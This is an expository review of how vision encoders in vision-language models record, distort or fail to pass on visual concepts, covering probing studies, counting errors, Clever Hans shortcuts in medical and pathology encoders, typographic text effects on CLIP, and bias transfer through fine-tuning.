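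Models still make visual errors on newer, harder tests. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% on recognising objects, colors, actions and relations, up from 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 31.7% on tasks that require a model to connect its answer to particular places in the image, and 27.5% on the counting tasks among them. OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether these errors begin in an encoder, the language model or the connection between them.

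## Concepts the encoder records but the full system does not use

A wrong answer from a vision-language model does not show which component failed. If the model answers that a van's door is closed when it is open, a better encoder might fix the mistake or change nothing. Researchers who inspect the vectors at each stage of open models have often found the right information inside systems that give the wrong answer. They have also found systems that answer correctly about things their encoder seemed to have missed.

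### Three explanations for one wrong answer

The encoder's vectors may not record whether the van's door is open. They may record it in a form that is hard to read, for example because it depends on small differences in a few patch tokens and on where those patches lie. Or the information may be easy to read but have no effect on the language model's answer, perhaps because parked vans usually have their doors closed. The concept is missing in the first case and unused in the other two.

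Two tests on the same frozen vectors help separate these explanations. The simple test might be a linear classifier on the average of the patch tokens, and the flexible one a small network that receives every patch token and its position.

| Explanation | Simple test | Flexible test | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails | Fails | A different encoder, or another view of the scene |
| Hard to read | Fails | Succeeds | Access to patch tokens, and training the later components on the concept |
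| Ignored | Succeeds | Succeeds | Training or adjusting the language model |

Success on either test is more conclusive than failure. For example, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes that a poor result from averaged vectors does not prove that the patch tokens lack the information.

These explanations cover only questions that a model can answer from the image alone. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied questions that also need outside knowledge and found that the VLM still answers some of them wrongly after recognising what the image shows.

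### Left and right with the same frozen encoder

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with VLMs that contain CLIP's image encoder, frozen throughout training. The tests used pairs of images that differ in how two objects are arranged, such as a mug to the left of a plate and a mug to its right. To get a pair right, a model had to choose the correct caption for both images, so guessing would score 25%.

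CLIP chose the caption whose vector was most similar to the image's summary vector. It got about two of the 103 left/right pairs correct (1.9%), far below chance, because it usually preferred the same caption for both images. LLaVA-1.5 estimated the probability that each caption described the image, and got 93.2% correct. Two other VLMs with the same frozen encoder reached 95.1% and 96.1%.

LLaVA-1.5 could not have chosen the right captions unless the encoder's vectors recorded the positions. Each caption was correct for one image in the pair, so the wording alone could not identify the right caption. An auditor who relied on CLIP's caption matching would have wrongly reported that the encoder did not record the positions.

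The encoder may still cause failures in other cases. When one object stood in front of or behind the other, LLaVA-1.5 got only 52.9% of pairs right and CLIP got 7.8%. On the MMVP images, which Li, Koh and Du converted to the same caption format, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0% and CLIP 14.0%.

#### What the summary token leaves out

CLIP matches captions using only the summary token, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch tokens. To measure the effect of this difference, Li, Koh and Du trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5, one with the usual patch tokens and one with only the summary token. They trained both the same way, using LoRA, a low-compute method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing layers. The patch-token version got 68.9% of left/right pairs right, and the summary-only version got 8.7%.

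The patch tokens therefore hold positional detail that the language model can use. The experiment is weaker evidence about the summary token, because a single vector gives the language model far less input than 576 do. The summary token might still contain the positions in a form that this training did not reveal.

Patch tokens alone did not raise CLIP's accuracy to chance. With new layers that weighted the patch tokens according to the caption, CLIP got 9.7% of the pairs right. Adding information about each patch's position raised this to 22.3%, still slightly below chance. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data made no difference, and a stronger text encoder did not help either.

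Li, Koh and Du had more success when they turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces a single vector from an image and a question together, then compared that vector with the captions as CLIP does. It got 95.1% right, but none without the question. A vector computed without a question has to work for any question, so it probably gives little weight to most details. The study covers only one CLIP encoder, and its fine-tuning runs were small, so a much larger run might have improved CLIP more.

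### When the encoder does better than the system

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern. They tested existing VLMs, each pairing one of four frozen encoders with the language model Vicuna, on six visual tasks. They then tried to solve the same tasks from the encoder's vectors alone, which they called a direct readout.

In low-level matching, for example, the VLM is given two photographs of the same scene, taken in different light or from different angles. One point is marked in the first and four in the second, and the VLM has to identify which of the four matches. The direct readout compares the patch vector at the first point with those at the four candidates and picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. For depth, the researchers trained a small network on the frozen vectors to estimate distance.

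| Task | DINOv2, direct readout | VLM with DINOv2 | Same VLM, blank image | CLIP, direct readout | VLM with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 53.2% | 18.1% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Matching parts by function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 17.1% |
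| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 76.1% | 53.8% |
| Finding the odd 3D object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 50.3% | 32.8% |

Guessing would score 25% on the three tasks with marked points, and 50% on depth and art style. The results with a blank image show how little the VLMs relied on the photographs. In low-level matching, the VLM with DINOv2 did worse with the photographs than with a blank image. Its distribution of answer letters was also similar in both cases, which suggests that its answers mostly reflected the language model's biases.

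The encoders also ranked differently once they were built into VLMs. DINOv2 gave the best direct readout on five of the six tasks, but a developer who chose it for that reason would not have had the best VLM on any of the six. However, most of the VLMs scored close to chance, so their order may be largely noise.

To find where the information went unused, Fu and colleagues repeated several of the readouts on the projector's output vectors and on vectors inside the language model. The readouts generally kept working until the last layers. The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of trainable weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. According to the paper, the original training adjusted only the projector, so the language model had little chance to learn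 to use the images. But Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained as part of the VLM, showed similar gaps.

Other studies have found the same insensitivity to images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 examples on which Qwen3-VL's answers hardly responded to changes in the image. Linear probes on the encoders of six VLMs could still tell the changed images from the originals 72% to 79% of the time. This is weaker evidence than decoding the answer itself from the encoder would be, because a probe can detect that an image was altered without identifying what it shows.

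#### Giving the readout and the model the same information

The direct readouts had an advantage because they used the positions of the marked points, which a VLM has to find for itself. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much this matters. In one task, the VLM had to find an exact copy of a marked shape among four shapes in a second image. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the questions correctly. A readout that used the marked positions scored 100%, which is unsurprising because identical pixels produce nearly identical vectors. A probe limited to the vector from which the model produces its answer scored 64%, so a fair comparison reduced the gap from 59 percentage points to about 23.

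On photographs of different objects of the same kind, such a probe scored 43.3% and the model itself 43.8%, so the model had not worked out the right answer and then failed to give it. But a readout from the marked regions scored 16.3 points higher than the probe, so the image vectors contained information that the language model had not compared properly. Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder processes each image separately, so only the language model can compare them. An encoder audit can test whether the vectors contain the information needed for the comparison, but not whether the language model will make it.

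Zhang then kept the encoder frozen and trained only 32 of the language model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens. These heads linked the two images and contained 0.02% of the model's weights. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. But training other heads from the same layers gave 67.7%, and spreading a similar number of trainable weights across all layers gave 79.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the task rather than from the choice of heads.

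### Breeds, counts and positions

In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), Chandhok, Fan and colleagues tested several concepts at successive stages of the same VLMs. They trained linear probes on the vectors from the encoder and the projector, averaged over each image, and compared the probes' results with the VLMs' written answers. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5.

| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Written answer | Chance |
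|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds and bird species (7B) | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% | 6.6% |
| Counting one to four objects (7B) | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Left, right, above or below (7B) | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% | 25% |
| Left, right, above or below (13B) | 50.5% | 49.0% | 74.0% | 25% |

For breeds and species, almost all of the loss came after the projector. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples of each breed, while the VLM received only a list of names to choose from. A language model may have learned many facts about spaniels without learning which image vectors go with the word. Enlarging the language model closed only part of the gap. In the related LLaVA-NEXT, going from 7 to 34 billion weights raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the encoder probe stayed near 91%.

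For positions, the written answers were better than the probes. The probe must have missed information in the encoder's vectors, because the projector and language model work from the same vectors and reached 74% in the 13B model. A language model without images scored 25.6%, so the full system was not guessing from the wording. Chandhok and colleagues, who reported these results, conclude instead that the encoder loses spatial information.

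Averaging is the likely cause, because it discards the order of the patches. A classifier would score 50% if it could tell whether two objects were side by side or one above the other, but not which was on the left or on top. This explanation fits Li, Koh and Du's finding that the same family of encoder records left and right in its patch tokens.

LLaVA-NEXT is an exception to this reversal. Its written answers about positions were right 37.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the probe on its encoder.

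### How far a language model can compensate

If the encoder records a concept in a form that is hard to use, the language model may be able to compensate. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested this with parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A patch that shows only fur is hard to identify without the patches around it. They measured how highly the right word ranked when they translated each patch's vector into the language model's vocabulary. They then prevented the patches showing a body part from exchanging information with the rest of the image.

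Blocking this exchange in the language model made little difference, because the encoder had already combined the patches and the language model could use the result. Blocking it in both components caused a large drop. When it was blocked only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss. This recovery was strongest in LLaVA-1.5 13B and weaker in two 7-billion-weight models.

The other patch tokens still showed the rest of the cat, so the language model could combine them itself, but it could not have restored an ear lost in resizing.

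Adding a concept after the encoder's training may also be difficult. In *Multimodal Concept Mapping*, Boppana, Yun and colleagues trained encoders on synthetic shapes, withholding some colours, shapes and sizes until they trained the full system. Accuracy on the withheld concepts was much lower than on those the encoder had seen, and it fell as they withheld more. Letting the encoder keep learning generally helped.

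The experiment doesn't show that the frozen vectors lacked the new colours. The language model was small and also frozen, and it had to connect each new concept to an arbitrary string of characters. The encoders that saw fewer concepts also saw fewer images. Still, developers who rely on later training to teach something new to a system with a frozen encoder should test whether the system has learned it.

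### Shapes without names

One explanation for ignored concepts is that language models handle visual differences best when they have words for them. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on matching shapes across two images, using both familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, and irregular squiggles. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B answered 29.0% correctly, while a readout that compared vectors at the marked positions got 74.2%.

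The researchers then taught the model arbitrary names for the squiggles from single images, without matching exercises. Its accuracy rose to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects, 70.2% with people's names and 62.8% with random strings. In Gemma 3 4B, random strings worked best, so having a name probably matters more than the type of name.

Names are not essential, though. After training on 1,000 matching exercises, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 98.7% on new squiggles of similar complexity and 99.4% on simple mazes, which it had not trained on, but only 62.8% on the most complex mazes.

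Zhang disputes that the lack of a name explains why models fail to use information they have recorded. When the probe was limited to the model's own answer position, the gap between the probe's score and the model's was almost the same for familiar shapes and squiggles, differing by 1.8 points in the 8B model. Familiar shapes were easier for both the probe and the model. The two studies used different question formats, so their scores are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that names make matching easier, but that models still leave some recorded information unused.

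### Counts that a model records but misreports

Counting errors are often blamed on the encoder. *CountVideoBench* (2026) argues that CLIP-type training barely rewards encoders for recording how many objects an image contains, and that video models inherit this weakness. Part of its evidence is that CLIP fails to match images to captions such as "a photo of N objects". As with left and right, that test depends on CLIP's text encoder and summary token, so it may underestimate how much information about number the patch tokens contain.

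In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) studied four VLMs as they counted one to nine objects, mostly in synthetic images. At each layer of the language model, they trained one probe to predict the true count and another to predict the VLM's answer. All but the simplest type of probe could usually recover the true count, and they succeeded at earlier layers than the probes for the VLM's answer.

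The researchers also compared the directions that the two probes used. Suppose the true count changes a vector h along a direction w, while the VLM's stated number depends on how far h extends along a direction v. Adding an amount a of w changes that extent by:

v · (h + a w) − v · h = a (v · w)

If v and w are perpendicular, the count can change without affecting the answer. For nonlinear probes, the two sets of directions were close to perpendicular. This result is only suggestive, because different probes can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

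An intervention provides stronger evidence. In the smallest model, the researchers pushed the vector away from the wrong count and towards the right one, which raised accuracy on one set of images from about 27% to 46%. Pushing it in random directions did not help, so the direction clearly influences the answer. This is not a practical repair, because choosing the direction required knowing the true count.

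Their practical method used a probe to detect likely errors, then told the VLM that its answer was wrong and asked again. The largest gain was 15.6 points, from 34.6% to 50.2%. But challenging every answer raised the same model to 50.9%, so the gain came from the second attempt. The probe mainly helped by avoiding unnecessary repeats and, in some models, by keeping the VLM from abandoning correct answers.

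Prior knowledge can also override a recorded count. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on ordinary pictures and altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. Most wrong answers gave the usual number. The models' internal vectors held some of the evidence for the correct count, but the models attended less to the parts being counted when they gave the usual answer.

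Leading models sometimes miscount objects they have already listed correctly. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), GPT-6.1 listed every object exactly in 20 of 50 crowded scenes, but gave wrong totals in 19 of those 20. Sonnet 5.5 listed every object exactly in 39 scenes and gave wrong totals in all of them. A better encoder would not have prevented these mistakes.

### Why the studies disagree

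Much of the disagreement comes from the readouts. Averaging and image-caption cosine similarity both hide positions that the patch tokens record. A readout that uses marked positions has the opposite bias, because it doesn't have to find the right place in the image. Studies tend to attribute failures to the encoder when they use the first kind of readout and to the language model when they use the second.

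The tasks also place different demands on the later components. To determine whether a mug is left of a plate, the language model must relate a few tokens within one image. To match points, it must find labels, compare two images and choose a letter. To name a breed, it must link an appearance to a rare word. The language model can fail at any of these tasks even when the encoder's vectors are adequate.

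Training probably explains much of the rest. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, while about 35% involved spatial relations. Kamath and colleagues estimated the spatial share by hand at 4.7%, so the two teams must have counted different things, but both found spatial relations far more common in this data than in CLIP-style training captions. LLaVA-1.5 did better than its encoder probe on positions and much worse on breeds, as these shares would suggest. Two concepts are weak evidence, but fine-tuning experiments by Fu, Zhang, Shahgir and their respective colleagues also found that a few thousand examples or fewer can greatly improve performance on a neglected task.

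### False alarms and false reassurance

An encoder audit can therefore understate or overstate what the full system can do. If it finds that an encoder cannot tell left from right when a VLM built on it can, the developer might reject a suitable encoder or pay to run a second one. An audit can also give false reassurance, for example by finding that an encoder separates dog breeds with 92% accuracy when the finished product gets most of them wrong.

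An auditor can reduce the false alarms by testing patch tokens as well as the summary token, keeping the patch positions, and trying a nonlinear probe before reporting that a concept is missing. Improving the encoder test cannot remove the false reassurance, because the fault lies in components that the audit does not examine.

Auditing an encoder can prevent only the errors that the encoder causes. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common these are in answers to questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, the researchers used probes to check whether the VLM's internal vectors identified the object and supported the correct answer. They found such evidence for 84.4% of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6, which uses a CLIP encoder, and 70.0% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL.

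The probes can miss evidence or detect it by mistake, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors for which the vectors contained the evidence. Then:

μ ≥ 1 − P(no evidence found) / P(no evidence found after adding noise to the object)

Both probabilities refer to images the VLM originally got wrong. For LLaVA-1.6, the first is 15.6%, and the published bound implies that the second is about 69.3%. This gives 1 − 15.6/69.3, or 77.5%. The bound for Qwen2.5-VL is 61.0%. The formula assumes that the probes detect no evidence at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise has weakened it. This assumption could fail if the probes sometimes infer an object's colour from its surroundings.

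If the bounds hold, a perfect encoder audit could have warned of at most 22.5% of LLaVA-1.6's errors on these questions and 39% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The remaining errors may still be hard to fix. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the language model's attention to the relevant object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors for which they had found evidence and 12% of the others.

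## Distorted concepts, and whether further training removes them

A probe can also give false reassurance about the encoder itself. It normally scores low when the encoder lacks a concept, but it can score high when the encoder has a distorted version of it. If an encoder detects open van doors by the people beside them, the fault shows only when people stand beside a van with closed doors, or when the doors are open and no one is there.

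### How a companion feature can pass for a concept

Suppose a hospital that treats many patients with a certain lung disease prints a small mark on its X-rays. A researcher collects 1,000 X-rays from several hospitals, half of them showing the disease. The mark appears on 95% of the images with the disease and 5% of those without it.

| | Mark | No mark |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 475 | 25 |
| No disease | 25 | 475 |

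A probe that reads only the mark correctly classifies 950 of the 1,000 images, or 95%. It scores about the same on images set aside from the same collection, since they contain the mark in the same proportions. The system is later used at hospitals where the mark appears on half of the images with the disease and half of those without it, and there the probe is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researcher could have found the problem by scoring the 50 exceptions separately, because the probe gets all of them wrong.

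The vectors may also contain a genuine sign of the disease. Suppose this sign gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the mark. The best classifier for the researcher's collection weights each clue by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

mark: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

genuine sign: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

The mark outweighs the sign whenever the two clues disagree, so accuracy in use is still 50%, although the vectors could support 80%. Retraining the classifier on images where the mark is equally common with and without the disease reduces the mark's weight to ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 and raises accuracy in use to 80%. The encoder doesn't have to change. But if the vectors contain the mark and no genuine sign, retraining the classifier doesn't help, because the vectors never represented the disease and the mark hid its absence.

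A companion feature can help or harm, depending on the task. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, trained classifiers with and without information about where each patch lies in the image. Removing this information improved performance on satellite images, whose subject can appear anywhere, but severely reduced it on photographs of house numbers, where the task was to read the middle digit. An auditor therefore needs to know the intended use before calling a feature a distortion.

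### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers call this kind of success a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small changes in its handler's expression and posture.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such effects in models trained without task labels. One of their cases closely resembles the hospital-mark example. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed it. They passed the images through PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors.

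The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over images with and without COVID-19. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly, but it misclassified 40% of the GitHub images without the disease as COVID-19. The test set contained only 25 such images, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

#### Tracing the features behind a similarity

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find out what the encoder was responding to. This method divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions. It starts from the dot product of the images' vectors, Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′), where Φₖ(x) is entry k of the vector for image x. It then works backwards through the encoder's layers, splitting each value among the inputs that produced it in proportion to their contributions.

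As a simplified example, suppose one entry of the vector is 6 for the first X-ray, with 5 coming from a printed label and 1 from the lungs. For the second X-ray it is 4, with 3 from the label and 1 from the lungs. The product is 24, of which 15 comes from the two labels, 1 from the lungs in both images, and 8 from multiplying each image's label part by the other's lung part. Most of the similarity would come from the labels.

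In the COVID-19 examples that Kauffmann and colleagues present, the similarity PubMedCLIP found between pairs of X-rays came from text-like annotations on both images. This helps explain the false alarms, but the encoder may not be the only cause. Every image with COVID-19 came from GitHub, so any feature typical of that collection also helped the classifier fit its own training data. Repeating the X-ray test with a different encoder would have helped separate the two causes, but the study did not do this.

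#### Trucks, fish and factory defects

The same researchers compared several encoders on ordinary photographs. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are image-only methods that train an encoder to produce similar vectors for two altered crops of the same picture. The supervised network learned from category labels. The table shows how accurately linear classifiers built on each encoder distinguished eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish.

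| Encoder | Trucks, original images | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish, original images | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks to a logo in the corner of the pictures, and adding a logo to every image noticeably hurt only CLIP. In the fish photographs, all three encoders trained without labels responded more to people than to fish. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. A person in the middle of a picture is often enough to match two crops of it, and written words help CLIP match an image to its caption. Their explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different images than SimCLR and Barlow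 Twins, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

The truck case also shows that an encoder can distort a concept without lacking it. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on images with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images did not fall. The encoder had recorded enough about the trucks to identify them, but the logos had interfered.

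Some companion features are invisible to people. PatchCore, a system for finding factory defects, compares a frozen pretrained network's vectors for each product with its vectors for intact ones. PatchCore's F1 score, which penalises both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 after a switch to a better image-resizing method that smooths out fine pixel noise. An engineer would hardly expect better image quality to make the inspection system worse. After the same switch, a simpler detector that compares pixels directly missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Blurring the images first raised PatchCore's score to 0.96.

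### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathology provides the most thorough evidence of distortion outside the laboratory. Hospitals stain tissue differently and use different scanners, and these differences leave traces in the images. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on 2,000 small images covering five cancer types from five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar vectors, and calculated a robustness index:

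R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

Both numbers are totals over all the images. If an average image had 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, the index would be 0.75. Virchow2 was the only encoder to score above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Neighbours chosen at random from this collection would share an image's cancer type about 21% of the time, and its centre just as often. An index of 1 therefore means that cancer type and centre influence the neighbours equally, so an encoder with that score may still be sensitive to the centre.

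A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's vectors identified the hospital 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. This alone would not prove a distortion, because an encoder can record the hospital and the disease separately. But de Jong and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most common label among its closest neighbours, so they could trace each mistake to the images that caused it. If the hospital had no effect on the vectors, 20% of these misleading neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2's closest neighbours, the figure was over 95%.

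Later work found the problem in more encoders. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study by Kömen and colleagues that scored 20 encoders between 0.463 and 0.877 on a revised 0-to-1 index. Encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the vectors did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), vectors from the PLIP encoder clustered clearly by hospital, while those from KEEP clustered less. Average scores can also hide local failures. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) examined how robustness varies from image to image and found no encoder that was uniformly robust.

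Changing the encoder has worked better than correcting its output. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology encoders and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals grouped by hospital and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterward, they grouped by whether the tissue contained cancer instead of by hospital, although the researchers had used no images from those hospitals for fine-tuning.

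Yet a linear probe on Phikon-v2 improved only from 79.3% to 80.7% across 16 other datasets. This suggests that much of the biological information was already readable, and that fine-tuning mainly reduced the hospital's influence on which images counted as similar. The method worked less well on the older Phikon encoder, which still scored only 0.24 on the Dutch images.

### Written text in an image

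CLIP's response to logos and labels is one example of a wider weakness. Its image encoder learns to read during training, and a word written in an image can override what the rest of the image shows. Researchers call deliberate uses of this weakness typographic attacks, but ordinary text can have a similar effect.

Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, asked VLMs whether a particular object was present in a photograph. They then also printed the question on a white strip below the picture, about 5% of the picture's height, while still asking it in the usual way. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, fell from 84.0% to 64.0%. A blank strip made no difference, so the text caused the drop. When the question appeared only in the image, with a general instruction to answer it, accuracy fell to 55.0% and the model answered "yes" 99% of the time. The model's tendency to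 agree may explain part of this second result, so the first comparison is better evidence of the text's effect.

Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder, improved from 80.2% to 83.0% when the question also appeared in the image, so sensitivity to text is not inevitable in VLMs. However, it is not limited to CLIP, since *Not What You Asked For* (2026) notes that SigLIP, which many newer robot controllers use, is also vulnerable to typographic attacks.

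Researchers have tried to repair the encoder by weakening the parts that process text. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) suppressed attention heads that carry information about text. This improved object recognition under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced general accuracy by up to 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar intervention also improves VLMs' answers under attack. These results are consistent with the idea that CLIP still records the object when the text overrides it. Suppressing text would be a poor choice for a product that has to read labels.

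### The case that later systems inherit a bias

Developers normally use an encoder as part of a larger system, so it matters in practice whether training the later components removes a distortion. Most research on this concerns social bias, meaning either unequal performance for different groups of people or a false association, such as one between gender and age. Researchers use the term "bias transfer" when a bias passes from a pretrained model to the system built on it.

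#### What the theory guarantees

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, cite proofs by other researchers that fairer representations lead to fairer results in later tasks. A simple version starts from the total variation distance d between the vectors of groups A and B. This is the largest difference, over all possible sets of vectors, between the two groups' probabilities of falling in the set. A classifier that says "yes" or "no" simply picks a set of vectors for which it says "yes", so:

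|P(yes | A) − P(yes | B)| ≤ d

If d is 0.1, no classifier that uses only the frozen vectors can output "yes" for one group more than 10 percentage points more often than for the other. A large d allows unequal treatment but does not guarantee it, because a classifier can ignore the features on which the groups differ. The bound limits differences in the rate of "yes" answers, not in accuracy, so a system could satisfy it and still make more mistakes about one group.

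#### Experiments with frozen layers

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence that frozen encoders pass on bias. The researchers trained a network to distinguish old faces from young ones, using photographs that contained disproportionately many old men and young women. They then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on equal numbers of men and women, with old and young balanced in both groups. The new classifier still tended to label men as old and women as young.

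In another experiment, Salman and colleagues started with a network trained on a collection where dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. They then adapted it to photographs of dogs and cats without any people. The adapted network was still more likely to classify an image as a dog when a person was present, whether they froze the earlier layers or updated them.

A linear classifier shows why. For an image x with label y, the gradient of the usual loss is:

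∇ = (σ(w · x) − y) x

Here w is the vector of weights and σ converts a score to a probability. Each training step changes w by a multiple of x. If a direction v represents the presence of people and is perpendicular to every image in the new collection, then w · v never changes, so training on the new data cannot correct the classifier's response to people.

Biases also carried over when the source images were not specially selected. A standard network trained on ImageNet associates yellow circles with tennis balls. After Salman and colleagues adapted it to CIFAR-10, a small dataset with no tennis-ball category, adding a yellow circle still skewed its predictions. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not have this bias. In a test with a planted pattern, training on balanced data removed the bias when all layers could change, but not when only the last layer could.

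### The case that new training data matter more

#### Studies of text encoders

Earlier studies of text encoders had given mixed results. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reduced bias in the text encoder RoBERTa while training it on one task, then fine-tuned it on another. For hate-speech detection, their main measure was the sum, across social groups, of the difference between the false-positive rate on sentences naming the group and the overall rate. On one dataset, the total was 20.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and 12.2 when bias had been reduced during the first task. But training on the first task without reducing bias also lowered the total, to 14.0, so the bias reduction itself may have contributed little.

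Freezing the repaired encoder did not consistently preserve the repair in tests by Jin and colleagues. It reduced the total from 12.2 to 7.8 in one comparison, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 when they swapped the two collections. In a test on tweets in African American English, freezing cut the share that the system correctly treated as harmless from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that freezing leaves the system less able to learn the new task, so it relies on simple but misleading clues.

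Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that debiasing a model before fine-tuning made little difference to its bias afterwards. In one experiment, they applied a debiasing method to RoBERTa at various strengths, then fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations, using a set of more than 400,000 online biographies. At every strength, the fine-tuned classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

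The fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's relative success on them. The biases in RoBERTa and the finished classifier were correlated at 0.43, but mainly because both reflected the same social patterns.

Even so, repairing the fine-tuning data isn't easy. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns, the pattern of bias hardly changed. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, removing every mention of a social group reduced bias only if RoBERTa had not been pretrained. The pretrained version classified the word "gay" as toxic even on its own. RoBERTa had probably learned this association from the web, and deleting the word from the fine-tuning data gave it no counterexamples.

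#### Overwriting a bias in image models

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, ran a more systematic test with images. They pretrained one network to classify celebrities by gender, and three others to detect hats, fringes or chubbiness. They fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 photographs to detect one of 11 other attributes. They then compared how often the network wrongly detected that attribute in women and in men.

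Starting from the gender network produced more bias than starting from the others for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for seven others. The new network was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, when it was harder to detect than gender, and when there were few training images. The choice of starting network stopped affecting the bias at about 512 training images for earrings, but only at about 4,096 for eye bags.

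Modest changes to the data could also reduce the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the training examples with eye bags, and the best-performing pretrained network wrongly detected eye bags in men 46 percentage points more often than in women. Raising that share to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points without lowering overall performance. Raising it to 40% reduced the gap to 5 points but slightly lowered overall performance.

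These results are encouraging for developers who update the encoder, but less so for those who freeze it, because Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer. Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases, which Wang and Russakovsky attribute to freezing.

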